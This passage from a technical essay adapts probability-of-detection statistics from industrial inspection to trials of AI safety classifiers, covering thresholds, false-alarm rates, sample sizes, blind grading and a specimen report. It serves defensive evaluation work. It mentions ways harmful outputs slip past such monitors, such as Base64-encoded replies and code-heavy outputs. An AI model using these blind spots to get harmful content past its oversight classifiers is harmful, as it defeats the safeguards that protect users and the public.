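Reviewing the outputs with the highest scores below the threshold finds more misses for the same effort. Suppose the classifier flags 80 harmful outputs, and reviewers check 400 of the 900 highest-scoring unflagged outputs and find 12 harmful ones, which implies about 27 misses among the 900. They also check 100 of the other 9,000 unflagged outputs and find none. The estimated detection rate is 80/107, or 75%, but finding no misses in a sample of 100 is compatible with as many as 266 among the 9,000. The low-scoring group may also contain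 some of the most worrying misses, such as replies in Base64 that the classifier can't decode.

To demonstrate 90% detection for the original 10,000 outputs, reviewers would have to check about 2,800 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful. Planting known harmful outputs among the real ones takes less work, since the 29-out-of-29 test needs only 29 of them. But the result applies only to outputs like the planted ones, and reviewers would still need a random sample to find harms that nobody had thought to plant.

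## False alarms, thresholds and the design of a trial

A detection curve means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because a classifier that flags everything has perfect detection. Testers should measure both, according to the Department of Defense handbook, because a POD estimate "has little utility" if it comes with too many false alarms.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier's scores, on the logit scale, average *a* − 4 for harmful outputs of grade *a* on a ten-grade scale and −6 for harmless outputs. In both cases the scatter is normal with an SD of 2. If the classifier flags anything that scores above *T*, then

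POD(*a*) = Φ((*a* − 4 − *T*) / 2)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((*T* + 6) / 2)

and a90 is *T* + 6.56. Raising the threshold by one unit raises a90 by one grade.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection at grade 5 | a90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.71 | 5% | 97% | 3.9 |
| −1.35 | 1% | 88% | 5.2 |
| 0.18 | 0.1% | 66% | 6.7 |
| 0.58 | 0.05% | 58% | 7.1 |

Every row describes the same classifier, but a developer who published the a90 from the first row with the false-alarm rate from the last would be reporting a combination that the classifier doesn't achieve.

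The Department of Defense handbook plots this trade-off against the decision threshold. As the threshold rises, the false-alarm probability falls, while a90 and a90/95 rise. Readers can choose the highest false-alarm rate they would accept and read off the corresponding a90/95. The handbook lists a plot of a90/95 against threshold among the minimum contents of a summary report. A classifier tester can draw this plot from saved scores without rerunning the classifier.

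In one of the handbook's examples, a threshold of 200 gives an estimated false-alarm rate of 11%. That estimate comes from only eight noise readings, and adding readings from three more inspections of the same specimens lowers it to 7%. According to the handbook, both rates are too high for a useful inspection.

Both estimates come from a normal distribution fitted to the noise. This is risky for much lower false-alarm rates, which depend entirely on the tail of the distribution. For the invented classifier, a threshold of 0.18 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1% if harmless scores are normally distributed, but 0.37% if they follow a logistic distribution with the same mean and SD. Counting actual false alarms avoids assuming a distribution but requires many harmless outputs.

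### The rates that deployed classifiers need

Few people would use a chatbot that refused 7% of harmless requests. Anthropic's prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38% for a later version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* treats even that rate as an obstacle to deployment. The production system it describes refused 0.05% of queries when Anthropic ran it on real traffic in December 2025. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the false-alarm rate was probably a little lower.

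The false-alarm rate must be very low because harmful outputs are rare. Suppose a service produces a million replies a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 90 of those. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless replies, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. At 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless replies, and about 15% of flags are correct.

The false alarm rate also depends on the unit of counting. The Department of Defense handbook suggests counting false alarms by component if a single one is enough to retire the component. For a classifier that ends a conversation when it flags a reply, the equivalent unit is the conversation. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 0.1% per reply interrupts 2% of harmless 20-reply conversations. At the same rate per step, an AI agent that takes 500 steps to finish a task would have a 39% chance of being interrupted.

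The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless outputs the tester uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two systems with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

Using two classifiers in sequence makes a low false-alarm rate easier to achieve. In the production system, a first stage that used little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate second stage, and the two scores together determined whether to refuse. The first threshold could be lenient because crossing it alone didn't cause a refusal. But a harmful output that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the detection curve has to describe the whole system.

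### How many harmless outputs to test

When a contract requires a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, the Department of Defense handbook asks for at least 1,000 independent opportunities for a false alarm. That isn't enough for 95% confidence, because a classifier with a true rate of exactly 0.1% has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms in 1,000 harmless outputs. The number required, *n*, has to satisfy

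0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05,

which gives 2,995 outputs with no false alarms. Showing a rate below 0.05% takes 5,990. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the rate.

A test that allows no false alarms often fails good classifiers. One with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would pass the 2,995-output test only 22% of the time. If the tester uses 17,000 outputs and allows up to ten false alarms, the same classifier would pass 76% of the time.

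The handbook also recommends at least three times as many unflawed sites as flawed ones, to discourage guessing and to estimate the false-alarm rate. For 60 harmful outputs, that means 180 harmless ones. Even if none of the 180 causes a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 1.7%, more than 30 times the rate of Anthropic's production system. Classifier testers should therefore base the number of harmless outputs on the false-alarm rate they need to demonstrate rather than on this ratio.

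Harmless outputs are easy to collect. A tester can take them from ordinary traffic and have people review only the ones that the classifier flags, since an unflagged output can't be a false alarm. But ordinary traffic contains few difficult cases, such as a history of nerve gas use, which a classifier has to distinguish from instructions for making the gas.

A separate set of harmless outputs on dangerous subjects would test this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a reason to report results on that set separately. It compared external classifiers with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. With all of them set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

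### How many harmful outputs, and at which grades

The Department of Defense handbook sets a minimum of 60 targets for hit/miss data but says that 120 give a significantly more precise result.

Annis and Gandossi (2012), in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection Curves*, calculated how the a90/95 a tester could expect changes as targets are added. They assumed a known logit curve with a true a90 of 0.264 in their units, and spaced the targets evenly over the sizes where the curve rises.

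| Targets | Expected a90/95 | Excess over the true a90 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.350 | 33% |
| 60 | 0.314 | 19% |
| 90 | 0.302 | 14% |
| 120 | 0.295 | 12% |
| 180 | 0.288 | 9% |
| 1,001 | 0.273 | 4% |

With fewer than 60 targets, the regression sometimes fails to converge or gives a curve that slopes downward. Annis and Gandossi say that using 90 targets is often worthwhile, but that using more is often not cost-effective. Their advice reflects the cost of making realistic cracks in metal. Model outputs are much cheaper, although people still have to grade them, so a developer has little reason to stop at 90.

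The sizes of the targets matter as much as their number. Annis and Gandossi recommend covering the sizes at which the probability of detection runs from about 3% to 97%. When they placed all 60 targets below the size with 50% detection, the expected a90/95 rose from 0.314 to 0.392. That value is almost twice the size of the largest target in the trial. A tester who doesn't know where the curve rises can run a small pilot on separate outputs. If doubt remains, a range that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

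Extreme outputs that the classifier almost always catches add little to the estimate of where the curve rises, but they are the only way to find a plateau. A classifier trial therefore needs many outputs in the range where the curve rises and another group at the highest grade, large enough to bound the probability of detection there directly.

### What would justify 90% and 95%

The 90% and 95% in a90/95 are conventions. In *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, Bismut and Straub argue that choosing a threshold to meet them, without analyzing the decision that follows, can waste some of an inspection's value. They measure that value as the expected cost without the inspection minus the expected cost with it, so an inspection whose result never changes a decision has no value.

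One of their examples is a voltage measurement that shows whether the steel inside a concrete structure has started to corrode. The chance of corrosion is 5%, repair costs €5 million, and leaving corroded steel alone costs €50 million. Without a measurement, the best choice is to do nothing, at an expected cost of €2.5 million. A threshold from an earlier study detects 90% of corroded structures but also flags 29% of sound ones, and using it lowers the expected cost to €1.9 million. The best threshold lowers it to €1.4 million. By their figures, it detects only about 71% of corroded structures but flags only 10% of sound ones.

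The 90% threshold therefore costs 34% more than the best one. The result depends on the prices. If neglected corrosion cost €500 million, the best threshold would detect well over 90%.

For a classifier, the expected cost per output is

Σ *p*ₐ·(1 − POD(*a*))·*c*ₐ + *p*₀·*f*·*c*₀,

where *p*ₐ is the share of outputs at severity *a*, *c*ₐ is the cost of missing one, *p*₀ is the share that are harmless, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *c*₀ is the cost of a false alarm. The costs of severe harms are mostly guesswork, but the formula can still show what a threshold implies. Suppose that, over a million replies, lowering the threshold catches five more extreme outputs and raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. Ignoring milder harms, the change is worthwhile only if missing an extreme output is at least 1,800 times as bad as a false alarm. People can argue about that number more usefully than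 about whether 90% sounds high enough.

The shares in the formula have to come from real use because a trial deliberately includes a larger share of severe outputs. Bismut and Straub illustrate the problem with a hypothetical inspection in which a repair costs 1 unit. The threshold chosen from a trial with too many badly damaged parts had an apparent expected cost of 0.63, but its expected cost in use was 0.81. The threshold chosen from a representative trial had an expected cost of 0.76 in use.

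The required detection rate should depend on how many misses people can tolerate. If a service would produce 1,000 harmful outputs of one kind in a year, a classifier with 90% detection lets 100 through. That might be acceptable for insults, but not for working instructions to make a pathogen. A limit of one miss a year requires 99.9% detection. Demonstrating that rate takes 2,995 harmful outputs without a miss, and it may be hard to find that many distinct examples. Aircraft inspectors can accept 90% partly because they may get another chance to find a missed crack before it becomes dangerous, whereas a harmful reply can do its damage as soon as someone reads it.

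Raising the confidence level takes far fewer additional outputs than raising the detection rate. With no misses allowed, demonstrating 90% detection takes 29 outputs at 95% confidence and 44 at 99%, whereas demonstrating 99% detection at 95% confidence takes 299. Higher confidence is especially worthwhile for a developer who tests many versions. If 20 versions all fall just short of 90% detection, and each is tested on its own set of outputs, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck at 95% confidence.

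### Rules for the trial

People should grade the severity of every output without seeing the classifier's result. A grader who knows that the classifier missed an output may rate it as less serious, which would remove the miss from the severity grade where misses matter most.

The test outputs also have to be new to the classifier, meaning that it hasn't been trained on them or on paraphrases of them. The Department of Defense handbook similarly warns against letting the inspectors or the inspection system become familiar with the specimens. In one test of fixed attacks, *Constitutional Classifiers++* used only attacks from red-team members whose work had never gone into training. This is a stricter separation than dividing the attacks at random, since one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

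In the same test, though, the researchers chose the relative weights of two classifiers to let the fewest attacks through. Equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably made little difference. Choosing weights this way is reasonable when designing a classifier, but a POD report needs results from outputs that played no part in the design. The handbook likewise rules out "tuning" an inspection procedure to get a high score.

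Before the trial, the developer should freeze the classifier and fix the threshold at the value planned for deployment. If that value isn't known yet, the handbook's procedure is to report detection as a function of the threshold. Someone outside the development team should hold the severity grades until the classifier has finished. The handbook gives a similar role to a test monitor and requires a log of every inspection. If the system fails partway through, the handbook has the tester report the failure and repeat the whole affected part of the trial. The same rule would be sensible for classifier timeouts.

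The handbook allows no change to the process after the trial unless another demonstration shows the effect of the change. For a classifier, changes include retraining it, moving its threshold and replacing the model it guards. Replacing the model matters particularly if the classifier includes a probe, because a probe reads the model's internal activations, which differ in a new model. The new trial needs new outputs, since the developers will have studied the ones the classifier missed in the old trial.

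### A specimen report

The handbook's summary report must state whether the inspection met its requirement and, if it didn't, explain why and suggest remedies. Failing to reach a90/95 is therefore a valid result to publish. The example below describes an invented classifier that did not reach it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 3.1, frozen March 2; reads the prompt and the complete reply |
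| Guarded model | Version 5 |
| Threshold | 0.62, fixed before the trial |
| Trial | March 9 to 20; an outside monitor held the grades |
| Requirement | 90% detection of extreme outputs, with 95% confidence |
| Reason for the requirement | The company expects 200 extreme outputs a year and accepts 20 misses |
| Severity scale | Mild, moderate, serious, extreme (ordinal); published rubric |
| Grading | Three people per output, blind to the verdict; ordinal alpha 0.74 |
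| Harmful outputs | 900, each from a different request; none in the training data |
| Source of outputs | A model trained not to refuse |
| Conditions tested | Single replies in plain English |
| Conditions not tested | Other languages, encodings, long conversations |
| Mild | 56 of 200 flagged (28%); lower bound 23% |
| Moderate | 138 of 200 flagged (69%); lower bound 63% |
| Serious | 183 of 200 flagged (92%); lower bound 87% |
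| Extreme | 274 of 300 flagged (91%); lower bound 88% |
| Method for bounds | Exact binomial, one-sided 95%, starting at the highest grade |
| Fitted curve | Logit in grade number; rejected (deviance 21, limit 6.0). Its a90/95 of 3.6 would have wrongly certified "extreme" |
| **a90/95** | **Not reached** |
| False alarms, ordinary traffic | 6 of 17,000 (0.04%); upper bound 0.07% |
| False alarms, harmless replies on dangerous subjects | 21 of 600 (3.5%); upper bound 5.0% |
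| Other thresholds | The lower bound for extreme outputs reaches 90% at a threshold of 0.48, with 0.2% false alarms; a new trial would have to confirm this |
| Missing results | Three timeouts; the tester repeated the affected batch |
| Notable misses | 11 of the 26 missed extreme outputs were mostly computer code |
| Adaptive attackers | Not tested |
| Conclusion | Requirement not met; retrain on harmful code and repeat the trial with new outputs |
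| Results apply to | This classifier version, threshold and guarded model only |
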